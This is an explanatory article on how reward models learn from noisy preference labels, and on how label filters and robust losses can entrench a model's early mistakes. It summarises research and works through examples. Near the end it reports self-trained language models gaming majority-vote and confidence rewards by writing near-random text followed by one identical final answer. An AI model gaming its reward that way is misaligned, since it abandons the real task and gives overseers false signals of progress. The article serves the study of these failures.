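# Can noise-robust reward learning entrench a model's early mistakes?

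## Reward learning from unreliable labels

Reward learning is a way to train AI systems to pursue goals that nobody can write down as a formula. People compare pairs of results, such as two answers from a chatbot or two short clips of a simulated robot, and say which is better. Each judgement is called a preference label. Developers use the labels to train a reward model, a neural network that scores any answer or clip, and then use the scores to train the chatbot or robot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when used with language models, and usually preference-based reinforcement learning when used with robots.

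Some labels are wrong, and a reward model that learns from them passes the errors on. Many methods therefore screen labels during training, commonly by comparing each label with the reward model's current prediction and treating labels that don't match as suspect. But a partly trained reward model also makes mistakes, and the labels that would correct them don't match its predictions either. Such a screen could remove these corrections along with the errors, making an early mistake permanent.

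### How a label changes a reward model

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two answers, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the scores counts. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2.2 gives 90%. For a robot clip, the score is the sum of the scores for each moment in it.

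*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes training as fitting a binary classifier that tells the preferred answer from the other one. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a single label is $-\ln P(\text{label})$. The loss is 0.11 for a label to which the model gave a probability of 90%, 0.69 at 50% and 2.3 at 10%, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A large loss therefore means that the model rated the label improbable.

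The loss also determines how strongly each label affects the scores. Its slope with respect to the score gap has size $1 - P$, so a label that the model gave a probability of 10% has nine times as much influence as one that it gave 90%. Labels that contradict the model therefore affect it most. This is how an ordinary reward model corrects its mistakes, but it also gives extra influence to wrong labels that the model rightly considered unlikely.

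### Where wrong labels come from, and how many there are

Label noise means labels that differ from what the annotator would say on reflection, or from the standard the developers want the model to learn. Some of these labels are simple mistakes. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a test suite for robot learners, includes simulated annotators that give the wrong answer at a fixed rate, and others that choose partly at random or judge a clip mostly by its ending.

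Other errors come from hard comparisons. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) gives the example of two clips that differ only in a barely visible soccer ball. AI judges, which often replace human annotators, have their own biases. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a bias toward long answers that contain factual errors.

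Asking annotators to check their own work may not help much. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between chatbot answers and then justify their choices. On some trials, Wu secretly showed them the answer they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen, and participants missed 91% of these swaps. Because Wu made the swaps deliberately, this figure does not estimate how often real labels are wrong.

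Some conflicting labels also reflect real disagreement between annotators. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites agreement rates of 73% to 76% from two well-known RLHF projects. Two annotators who want different things may both label correctly according to their own preferences, but a reward model that gives each answer a single score cannot fit them both.

Estimates of total label noise vary widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise at 5% to 20%. For *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) asked five students with no robotics background to judge a simulated robot's backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' labels contradicted a reward function that experts had written by hand. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, an error-finding tool, on five public preference datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1%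 of UltraFeedback, 39% of HH-RLHF (Anthropic's comparisons of assistant answers) and 48% of SHP (Stanford's preferences from Reddit).

The two high figures are probably too high. Cleanlab counts labels that a trained classifier contradicts, whether or not they are wrong. For HH-RLHF it checked 321,600 items, exactly twice the dataset's 160,800 training pairs, which suggests that the classifier judged each answer without seeing the other one in the pair. A decent answer that lost to a better one would then look like an error. Also, if 39% of the labels were wrong at random, a perfect judge would match only 61% of held-out labels. Yet a small reward model that Wu trained on HH-RLHF still matched more than 61% after Wu had reversed another 30% of its training labels.

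### Uniform and feature-dependent noise

The harm done by a given rate of label noise depends on which pairs are mislabelled. Li and colleagues define a noise function, which gives the probability that the label for a particular pair is wrong. If the function is constant, the noise is uniform, as when a simulated annotator reverses one label in ten regardless of what the clips show. If the probability varies with what the annotator is comparing, the noise is feature-dependent. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) gives a simple language-model example, in which the experimenters reverse labels according to answer length to create a bias towards shorter answers.

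Uniform noise has a convenient property. Suppose people prefer A to B with probability $P$, and each label then flips with probability $\varepsilon$. The dataset will show a preference for A at the rate

$$\tilde{P} = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)P$$

With a flip rate of $\varepsilon = 0.3$, a 90% preference appears as 66% in the labels. Any flip rate below one half moves the observed preference closer to 50% but doesn't reverse it. With enough data, a model trained as if every label were correct will therefore still rank most pairs correctly, but with less confidence.

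That guarantee does not hold for feature-dependent noise. If 10% of all labels are wrong but the errors all fall on one eighth of the pairs, then 80% of the labels in that eighth are wrong, and collecting more of them only makes the model more confident in the wrong answer.

Two experiments show how much the pattern of label errors matters, though their results seem to conflict. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF. When the reversals were random, the reward model ranked about 20% of test pairs differently from one trained on clean labels. When Wu instead reversed the pairs with the smallest gap between scores, that figure rose to 40%. Li and colleagues found errors on close pairs much less harmful. They had a small vision-language model label images of a pole balancing on a cart, and it got 46% of the comparisons wrong. An agent trained on those labels still reached a return of −201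 (closer to zero is better), against −2,237 with uniform noise at the same rate, because most of the errors were on nearly identical images. One likely reason for the difference is that Wu reversed every one of the closest pairs, which gives a consistent false signal. In the pole task, confusing two nearly equal angles does little harm as long as the clear cases are labelled correctly.

### What noise does to a learner with no protection

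Shen and colleagues report a reassuring result for language models. They trained reward models from four base models on four public datasets, flipping a growing share of labels at random, and concluded that performance was unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels were wrong. With 30% of labels wrong, the sixteen combinations of base model and dataset kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy.

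Reporting accuracy as a percentage of its peak understates the decline, because guessing is right half the time. A model that peaked at 70% accuracy and then fell to chance would still keep 71% of its peak. If the combination that kept 79% also peaked near 70%, it lost about three quarters of its advantage over chance.

Newer work supports the finding on accuracy but weakens it on nearly everything else. Wu found that reversing 10% of labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, a drop that few quality checks would detect. But the average score gap between better and worse answers halved when 16% of labels were wrong for a small reward model, and when 33% were wrong for a larger one with two billion parameters. To test whether this mattered, Wu had the corrupted reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the picks with a cleanly trained reward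 model. The benefit of picking shrank as corruption rose and was gone at 50%. Meanwhile, the corrupted models gave their own picks higher and higher scores.

Afsharrad and colleagues replaced labels on a seven-step scale with random ones. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when they replaced a quarter of the labels, and to 75.7% when they replaced half. A random label falls on the wrong side of the scale only three times in seven, so accuracy dropped visibly with roughly 11% and 21% of labels reversed, well below 30%. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) likewise reports rapid losses in performance for DPO and SimPO, two methods that train a language model directly on preference labels without a separate reward model.

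Robot learners, by contrast, have been considered sensitive to label noise since Lee and colleagues reported in 2021 that existing methods often did poorly when 10% of labels were wrong. Later results suggest that 10% is tolerable on some tasks but 30% is much more harmful. Cheng and colleagues tested PEBBLE, a standard learner with no protection against noise. On a walking task, it scored 877 with perfect labels, 749 with 10% of them wrong and 431 with 30% wrong. On a button-pressing task, its success rate fell from 100% to 93% and then 22% at the same error rates. Performance was worse at 30% even though the learner had twice as many labels as at 10%.

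The contrast between the two fields comes partly from what researchers measure. Accuracy on held-out pairs can stay high despite a good deal of noise, while a trained robot's return depends on every step from labels to final behaviour, as did Wu's test of picking answers. The number of labels also matters. The walking robot had 500 labels at the lower noise rate, compared with 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF, and random errors have little chance to average out among 500. Finally, a robot learner alternates between fitting the reward model and practising against it, so a bad reward model affects which clips the annotator sees next.

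### Defences that consult the model and defences that do not

The simplest defences treat every label alike. Robust DPO, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes it, assumes one flip rate for the whole dataset and corrects the loss so that the effect of flipped labels cancels out on average. Label smoothing replaces full certainty in a label with, say, 95%, but neither Lee and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues found that it helped much with robots. Neither method uses the model's prediction to adjust how far a label is trusted, so a label that contradicts the model still changes it more than one that agrees with it. Their weakness is that a single flip rate describes only uniform noise accurately.

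Other defences use the current model to decide how to treat each label. Filtering drops labels to which the model assigns low probability. The most common form is small-loss selection, which keeps the examples with the lowest loss, on the theory that networks learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. Flipping reverses the most improbable labels. Reweighting keeps every label but gives less weight to doubtful ones. RIME, a robot-learning method from Cheng and colleagues, both filters and flips. SelectiveRM, from Pan and colleagues, leaves out a fixed share of the data, choosing examples whose labels conflict with the model's scores for similar texts.

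Correcting the loss and selecting examples can both work as defences. Pan and colleagues added noise to three datasets and compared an unprotected learner with many alternatives of both kinds. The unprotected learner had the largest errors on all three datasets.

### Surprising labels and entrenchment

A defence against unreliable labels may use the model's own predictions to judge each label. When a label contradicts the model's current prediction, the label may be wrong, or it may be a corrective label, meaning that the label is correct and the prediction is wrong. The loss is equally large in both cases.

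Which cause is likelier depends on how the model's error rate compares with the annotator's. Suppose that, on some type of pair, the model has the order wrong with probability $q$ and the label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of surprising labels that are corrective is

$$\frac{q(1-\varepsilon)}{q(1-\varepsilon) + (1-q)\varepsilon}$$

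If the model errs on 5% of these pairs and the annotator on 20%, only 17% of the surprising labels correct the model, so dropping them all will probably help. If the model errs on 30% and the annotator on 10%, 79% of the surprising labels correct the model, and the same filter mostly discards correct labels. Dropping, discounting or flipping a correct label is a false rejection. A model that is accurate overall can still be wrong about nearly every pair of one type, and almost every surprising label on those pairs is a correction.

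Entrenchment occurs when an error persists or grows because the filter removes or reverses the labels that would have fixed it, and the same learner without the filter would have corrected it. To test for this, researchers can train the learner twice from the same starting point and on the same labels, once with the filter and once without, and compare the results on the pairs it got wrong early on. If both versions stay wrong, the problem is in the labels or the learner. If only the filtered version stays wrong, and the filter rejected correct labels for those pairs, the filter entrenched the error.

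Overall scores cannot show whether a filter entrenches early mistakes, since a filter may improve the average while preserving one mistake. A poor overall score doesn't prove entrenchment either. Li and colleagues compared RIME with three learners that have no filter, under several types of mostly feature-dependent noise, and on a running task RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases. Cheng and colleagues built RIME on only one of those three learners, PEBBLE. Even comparing RIME with PEBBLE does not isolate the filter's effect, because RIME also starts training its reward model before the first label arrives.

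## How a filter can turn a correctable error into a permanent one

Suppose a reward model is learning to compare two kinds of answer. Answer A is long and contains a factual error, while answer B is shorter and correct. Of the people who compare them, 80% say B is better. The other 20% miss the error and choose A. Early in training, the model was trained on many pairs in which the longer answer was better, and it now assigns a probability of 0.82 to A being better. The model is therefore wrong even though most of the labels are right. These numbers are invented, but real training uses the same arithmetic.

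### Ordinary training corrects the mistake

Let $p$ be the model's probability that A is better. The gap between the two scores, $r(A) - r(B)$, equals the log-odds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so pushing the gap down makes the model favour A less. Under cross-entropy loss, each label pushes the gap in its own direction with strength $1 - P(\text{label})$. An A label raises the gap by 0.18, and a B label lowers it by 0.82. The average push is

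$$0.2 \times 0.18 - 0.8 \times 0.82 = -0.62$$

The average push equals the share of A labels minus the model's probability $p$ for A, or 0.2 − 0.82 = −0.62. It moves the model towards the truth and stops only when $p$ reaches 0.2. If each update moves the gap by the average push, the model ranks B first after three updates.

### The same labels with a filter

Now add a filter that drops any label to which the model gives a probability below 0.25, which is the same as a loss above $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The model gives B only 0.18, a loss of 1.71, so the filter drops every B label. The A labels survive, and the average push becomes

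$$0.2 \times 0.18 = +0.036$$

The model now moves away from the truth. As $p$ rises, B labels become even less probable, so the filter never readmits them. The drift is slow, with $p$ reaching 0.96 after 100 updates. The usual training statistics would not reveal it, because the model's predictions match every label the filter keeps and its loss on those labels falls steadily.

Flipping the improbable labels is worse, because every label then becomes A and the push is +0.18, five times as strong. After 100 updates, the model gives A a probability of 0.99.

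Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed a truncated loss for image classifiers that works in the same way as the dropping filter. The loss becomes constant once the model's probability for a label falls below a threshold. A constant loss has no slope, so the label has no effect on training. They set the threshold at 0.5. In a choice between two answers, this would remove every label that contradicts the model's current ranking. They also warned against pruning by the model's own probabilities at the start of training.

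### The point of no return

If the model starts at 0.62 instead, it gives B a probability of 0.38, so the filter keeps the B labels. The push is 0.2 − 0.62 = −0.42, and the model recovers. The dividing line is 0.75, where the probability of B equals the filter's cutoff of 0.25. If a filter drops labels below a probability $k$, a model that starts above $1 - k$ cannot recover. Two models with the same labels and the same filter can therefore end up with opposite rankings, depending only on their probabilities when filtering began.

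Even a model that recovers becomes overconfident, though it ranks A and B correctly. Once $p$ falls below 0.25, the filter starts dropping the A labels, and $p$ continues past 0.2 toward 0, which represents complete certainty that B is better.

Because training uses small batches, chance can push a model over the line even when the average push is away from it. At 0.74, the average push is −0.54, well in the right direction. But if labels arrive one at a time, there is a one-in-five chance that the next one is A. That label moves the model over the line to 0.79, and no B label can then bring it back.

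"Permanent" here means for as long as the filter stays on. If the developers have kept the rejected labels and switch the filter off when the model has reached 0.96, cross-entropy pushes the model back at −0.76 and the error soon disappears.

### Mean-absolute-error loss: slow, but in the right direction

Some defences keep all the data but change the loss function so that wrong labels do less damage. Mean-absolute-error loss, for example, is $1 - P(\text{label})$, so it never exceeds 1, however improbable the label.

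Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017) proved in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* that this loss tolerates uniform noise. When there are two possible answers, A and B, their losses always add up to 1. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels flips at random, an average loss of $L$ on clean labels becomes $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)L$. As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the model with the lowest loss on clean labels also has the lowest loss on noisy ones.

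In the worked example, each label pushes the score gap with strength $P(1-P)$. That is 0.148 for A labels and B labels alike, so the majority wins:

$$0.148 \times (0.2 - 0.8) = -0.09$$

This is about a seventh of the push from cross-entropy, and the model needs 13 updates instead of three to rank B first. The delay grows with the model's confidence. Starting from a confidence of 0.99, the model needs about 180 updates with mean absolute error and eight with cross-entropy.

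Training with mean absolute error can be very slow in practice. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, Zhang and Sabuncu trained one network with mean absolute error and one with cross-entropy, both on clean labels. The first reached at most 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data, while the second reached 39.9% in seven.

Mean absolute error seems to harm preference learning much less than it harms classification with many categories. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues trained networks to judge which of two handwritten digits was larger. Their sigmoid loss, which is mean absolute error applied to pairs, reached 91.2% accuracy with clean labels, against 89.8% for cross-entropy. With 30% of labels flipped, it reached 80.9%, against 66.2%. The difference between the two tasks is probably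 due to where the models start. A classifier with 100 categories initially gives the right one a probability of about 1%, where the gradient of mean absolute error is about a hundredth of cross-entropy's. A reward model starts near 50%, where the gradient is about half of cross-entropy's. *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning* (2019) makes the related point that mean absolute error gives the most weight to examples whose labels the model considers moderately probable. Slow learning is therefore a serious problem only for a reward model that is already confident and wrong, which is the case that matters here.

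The robustness also has limits. Nishimori and colleagues show that losses of this type preserve the ranking of answers but not the size of the differences between them. In the example, $p$ would fall to 0, not 0.2. The proof concerns the model with the lowest average loss given unlimited data, and training a real network may not produce that model. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) found that networks initialized with weights from cross-entropy training could still overfit wrong labels under mean absolute error. For noise that varies from example to example, Ghosh and colleagues require an error rate below one half on every two-way comparison, a condition that feature-dependent noise can easily break.

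### The corrected loss of robust DPO

Robust DPO goes further and tries to undo the noise. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapted the DPO loss to a known flip rate $\varepsilon$. Their correction also works for reward models. If $\ell(y)$ is the cross-entropy loss for the label as given and $\ell(\bar{y})$ is the loss for the opposite label, the corrected loss is

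$$\hat{\ell}(y) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y) - \varepsilon\,\ell(\bar{y})}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss that the correct labels would have given. Its effect on training is simple: it adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to the push of every label. With a flip rate of 0.2 the addition is one third, so an A label pushes with strength 0.51 and a B label with 1.15. The average is

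$$0.2 \times 0.51 - 0.8 \times 1.15 = -0.82$$

That is the same push as if every annotator had chosen B. The corrected loss fixes the error faster than ordinary training does.

But each wrong label also changes the model more, and averaging out the errors takes more data. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that the method needs $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels as DPO would need with clean data. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate $\varepsilon$ of 20% and 25 times at 40%.

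This may be why results differ so much. In their own test, Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels on pairs of film reviews, trained reward models on them, and used those to train a language model to write positive reviews. The language model scored 0.78 on average when trained with the ordinary reward model, 0.94 with the corrected one, and 0.99 with one trained on clean labels. Nishimori and colleagues found no benefit from robust DPO, even though they gave it the true flip rate. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, robust DPO's answers beat reference answers 55.2% of the time, compared with 55.5% for plain DPO and 60.7% for the sigmoid loss.

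Developers seldom know the flip rate, but a bad guess does not reverse the direction of learning in the example. The push is about −0.70 with a guess of 0.1 and −1.07 with a guess of 0.3. With the overestimate, however, the push never fades and the score gap grows without limit.

### Which methods can reverse learning

In all these results, B labels outnumber A labels by four to one, so the average update goes in the wrong direction only if a method gives each A label more than four times the influence of each B label. Every row below starts from $p = 0.82$. The sizes of the updates depend partly on how each loss is scaled, but their signs do not.

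| Treatment of labels | Push from an A label | Push from a B label | Average push | Where $p$ ends up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected loss, flip rate 0.2 | +0.51 | −1.15 | −0.82 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy | +0.18 | −0.82 | −0.62 | 0.20 |
| Label smoothing, 20% | −0.02 | −0.62 | −0.50 | 0.32 |
| Mean absolute error | +0.15 | −0.15 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Hölder-DPO, $\gamma = 2$ | +0.13 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0 |
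| Dropping below 0.25 | +0.18 | 0 | +0.04 | 1 |
| Hölder-DPO, $\gamma = 4$ | +0.29 | −0.01 | +0.05 | 1 |
| Flipping below 0.25 | +0.18 | +0.18 | +0.18 | 1 |

Dropping and flipping labels can reverse learning. Label smoothing and mean absolute error only slow it down, and the corrected loss speeds it up. Whether reweighting reverses learning depends on the weights. Multiplying each label's cross-entropy gradient by the probability the model gave that label produces the same gradient as mean absolute error, so it doesn't reverse learning. Multiplying by the square of that probability is just enough to reverse learning at 0.82.

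Hölder-DPO shows how easily a smooth loss can move from one group to the other. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) introduces it as a loss in which a label's influence falls to zero as the model disagrees with it more strongly. The paper proves that DPO and robust DPO lack this property and treats that as a weakness, which it is when the model is already right. But the proof measures robustness at the correct model and assumes that this model gives wrong labels very low probability. A model at 0.82 in the example is far from the correct model, and it gives low probability to the correct labels instead.

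The outcome depends on $\gamma$, a setting that controls how fast the influence fades. At the default of 2, A and B labels have equal influence and the majority wins. At 4, an A label has about 20 times the influence of a B label, and the point of no return falls to 0.67. Fujisawa and colleagues tried several values with 40% of labels flipped at random, and the average reward was slightly higher at 6 (0.956) than at 2 (0.942). That average could hide an error confined to one kind of comparison.

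Filtering can also help. If A were the better answer and 80% of the labels were wrong, the filter would protect a correct model, while cross-entropy, mean absolute error and the corrected loss would all teach it the wrong answer. The model's probability and the labels are the same in both situations, so no rule that uses only these can distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires outside information, such as a second model whose probability for A is below 0.75 and which therefore keeps the B labels, or trusted labels that the filter may not remove.

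### What the example leaves out

**Generalisation from other comparisons.** In the example, only the labels for this one comparison change $p$. A real reward model uses the same parameters for every pair, so training on other pairs also changes $p$. This often helps correct the error, because the surviving A labels push toward A with a strength of only 0.036. Any stronger opposing push from related pairs will eventually bring $p$ back below 0.75, where the filter stops discarding B labels. If the filter flips labels instead, the error is harder to correct because the opposing push must exceed 0.18.

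Generalisation hurts when the related pairs contain the same mistake. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives the example of tired or otherwise affected annotators who shift a preference from 50% to 53%. That shift is negligible for one pair, but if it recurs across a class of prompts, the reward model can learn to favour the kind of answer it benefits.

Many filters drop a fixed percentage of labels, starting with the highest losses, instead of using a threshold. This helps when the model's error is widespread. If the whole dataset consisted of the A and B comparison, a filter that dropped 20% of labels would leave 60 B labels for every 20 A labels, and the push would be −0.46. Rarer errors have less protection. Suppose the comparison makes up 10% of the data, and the model is right about the rest, where 5% of labels are wrong. Every 100 labels then include 8 correct B labels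 and between 4 and 5 wrong labels elsewhere. A filter that drops 20 of every 100 labels will remove all of these.

Matching the share of dropped labels to the true noise rate, as Pan and colleagues recommend for SelectiveRM, would prevent this. The filter would drop only 6 or 7 labels in 100, and even if all of them were B labels, the few remaining B labels would still outweigh the A labels. But if an error affected only 1% of the data, the filter could still drop every label that corrects it.

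In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a loss close to mean absolute error and drop a fixed 20% of labels, those with the highest loss. They warn that dropping a larger share risks discarding good data. In one test, they had deliberately flipped 60% of the dropped labels, so up to 40% may have been correct. To recover some of the lost data, they try generating new answers to the dropped prompts, pairing each with one of the original answers and labelling the original as better. This restores the prompt but not the human judgement about which of the two original answers was better. They also keep whichever new pair has the lowest loss, so the replacement label tends to match the model's existing preference.

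**Thresholds that change over time.** Starting without a filter helps a great deal. A single unfiltered update takes the example model from 0.82 to 0.71, below the point of no return at 0.75. Tightening the filter later, as RIME does, protects against early errors but can make later ones permanent. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.40 lowers the point of no return to 0.60, so a model that was recovering at 0.65 gets stuck. Loosening the filter can free a stuck model if it happens soon enough. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 readmits the B labels during the first six updates, but by the seventh the model has passed 0.85 and the filter still excludes them.

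The example assumes a steady supply of comparisons between A and B, but people often label new behaviour as training goes on, which is called online learning. A robot or chatbot that earns more reward for A will produce more of A and less of B, so annotators increasingly compare one version of A with another. Comparisons between A and B, which could correct the model, become rare, and switching off the filter may no longer help much.

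Online learning could help correct the bias, because training against a biased reward can make the bias more visible in the answers, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes. As long, inaccurate answers become more common and more extreme, annotators may notice errors they used to miss. Developers may notice too, and change the filter. But until they do, the annotators' new labels still have to pass it, and a model that is confident about long answers in general will give those labels a low probability too. While the filter stays on, online learning is therefore more likely to be harmful. Pan and colleagues also argue that training against a faulty reward model amplifies its errors, although their experiments do not measure this separately.

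## Classifiers and language models trained on their own labels

If a filter flips every improbable label, the reward model learns only from its own predictions. Image classifiers can do the same through pseudo-labelling, in which a network labels unlabelled data and then trains on those labels. SURF, a robot-learning method, pseudo-labels pairs of clips that nobody has compared.

Suppose the comparison between A and B in the worked example has no human labels, and the model gives the wrong answer, A, a probability of 0.82. If the model labels the pair with whichever answer it considers more probable, every label is A and the push is +0.18, the same as with the flipping filter. If it uses its probabilities as a soft label, 82% A and 18% B, the push is 0.82 − 0.82 = 0, and the mistake stays as it is.

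### Confirmation bias in image classifiers

In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) used the term confirmation bias, borrowed from earlier work, for a network's overfitting to its own incorrect pseudo-labels. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with human labels for only 500 or 4,000 of the 45,000 training images. The network first made ten passes through the labelled images. It then predicted soft pseudo-labels for the rest, trained on all the images, and replaced the pseudo-labels with new predictions after each pass. Training lasted 400 passes.

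Mistakes could grow in this setup because an extra term in the loss rewarded confident predictions. Arazo and colleagues included the term because soft labels alone can give the network too little guidance. In the two-answer example, it would add a push of about +0.09 towards the wrong answer. With 500 human labels, there were 89 pseudo-labels for each human one, so the human labels could do little to counter this. During training, the network became much more certain about the images it had misclassified.

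Arazo and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixup, blends two images and their labels in the same proportions, so a picture that is 70% frog and 30% truck gets the label "70% frog, 30% truck". This discourages extreme confidence, which makes wrong predictions easier to reverse. The second repeats the human-labelled images so that every batch of 100 contains at least 16 of them. The table gives the share of validation images that the network misclassified.

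| Training method | 500 human labels | 4,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labelling alone | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| With 16 labelled images per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| With mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| With both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

The minimum number of labelled images per batch matters far more with 500 labels, when an ordinary batch contains about one labelled image, than with 4,000, when it contains about nine. Raising the minimum to 64 increased the error to 19.4%, perhaps because the network was then trained on the same 500 images too often. How well the remedies worked also depended on the network. A different network, Wide ResNet, still had an error of 29.5% with both remedies, and needed dropout and random colour changes to reach 10.9%.

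A network trained on the 500 labelled images alone misclassified 43.6% of test images, which suggests that naive pseudo-labelling was worse than ignoring the unlabelled images. The comparison is loose because the labels-only network used dropout and colour changes, which the pseudo-labelling network lacked. Even without them, pseudo-labelling with 4,000 labels reduced the error to 11.4%, from 19.3% with labels alone. Self-training seems to help a network that is already fairly accurate and harm one that is not.

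### The effect of early mistakes

Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022), in *Training from a Better Start Point*, tested directly whether early mistakes do more damage than late ones. They trained a small network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, a toy problem called two moons. They used FlexMatch, which trains only on pseudo-labels that the network is confident about. The final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 human labels per crescent, but much less accurate with two. In that case, training corrected few of the wrong pseudo-labels after the first 25 of 200 passes.

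Wen and colleagues then grouped the points by position, spread the few human labels through each group, and added the resulting labels to the network's own predictions for five passes. They did this at the start of training, or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and averaged the results over 20 runs. The earlier they added the labels, the more accurate the final network was.

The extra labels and the length of the help were the same each time, so the difference must come from the timing. Late help may fail because the network has already fitted its mistakes, or because too little training remains. The second explanation seems weaker, since even the latest help left 45 passes of training and an ordinary run did most of its correcting in 25. The problem is very simple, though, and its grouped labels were unusually good.

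On CIFAR-10 with only ten human labels, similar help at the start raised average accuracy from 58% to 68%. Each average covers only three runs, with standard deviations of 13 and 16 points, so the gain could be luck. If it is real, early guidance doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful, since only about 52% of the grouped labels were correct. When Wen and colleagues chose the ten images carefully instead of at random, the help raised accuracy from 77% to 83%, with much less variation. They removed the extra labels after 7,000 of about a million training steps, because by then the network had more to gain from its own predictions and the extra labels could hold it back.

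### Language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

Developers often train language models on mathematics by reinforcement learning, rewarding final answers that match a known solution. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces test-time reinforcement learning, which does not use known solutions. The model answers each problem 64 times, and the method treats the most common answer as the correct label. Answers that match the label earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The labels change as the model's answers change during training.

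Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a hard school competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

Some of this improvement must have come from correcting mistakes. On AMC, another competition set, a smaller model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial majority answers. If the model had learned to solve only the problems that the initial majority got right, its accuracy could not have risen above the majority's. It must therefore have learned to solve some problems whose first pseudo-label was wrong, presumably by generalising from others.

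Zuo and colleagues offer another explanation for why wrong pseudo-labels did so little harm. Early in training on AIME, the majority answer was right for only 37% of problems, but 92% of the rewards were right. The model's wrong answers were so varied that most didn't match the wrong majority answer, and so correctly received no reward. But when the majority answer is wrong, the method rewards only wrong answers. Most of the 92% consists of rewards it rightly withheld, so the figure is a poor measure of which answers it reinforced.

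### Collapse into confident agreement

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model for longer, also with majority-vote rewards. On DAPO, a collection of 17,398 competition problems, accuracy on separate tests at first rose as fast as it did in training with known solutions. It peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps, at three quarters of the level that training with known solutions eventually reached, and then fell sharply. Meanwhile the reward jumped, because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This made the votes unanimous, which earns the maximum reward.

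In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give an example of a model trained on majority votes that still reasoned correctly but gave the wrong final answer. Asked to write a nested fraction as m/n and add m and n, the model correctly worked out 109/33 and the sum, 142, but then gave its final answer as 0. The accuracy of its pseudo-labels had risen briefly during training before falling to almost zero.

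Rewarding confidence directly has similar results. One common measure, self-certainty, is high when the model strongly favours a few next words. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), two small models' self-certainty kept rising while their accuracy on held-out mathematics problems fell to zero. A model that Zhang and colleagues trained with a related reward repeated a few words until it reached the length limit. *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that majority voting and confidence rewards both push a model towards giving the same output every time.

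In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared many rewards of this kind and found the same rise and fall with all of them. They argue that such rewards only sharpen preferences the model already has, which helps if its confident answers tend to be correct. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on the model's initial abilities and less on the method's details.

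In the collapse, the model learned a new way to earn the reward, which is not quite the same as an early mistake becoming permanent. The model in the fraction example could still solve the problem, and nothing suggests that it initially answered 0. To see whether early mistakes persist, researchers have to track a model's answers to individual problems during training.

### Following individual problems

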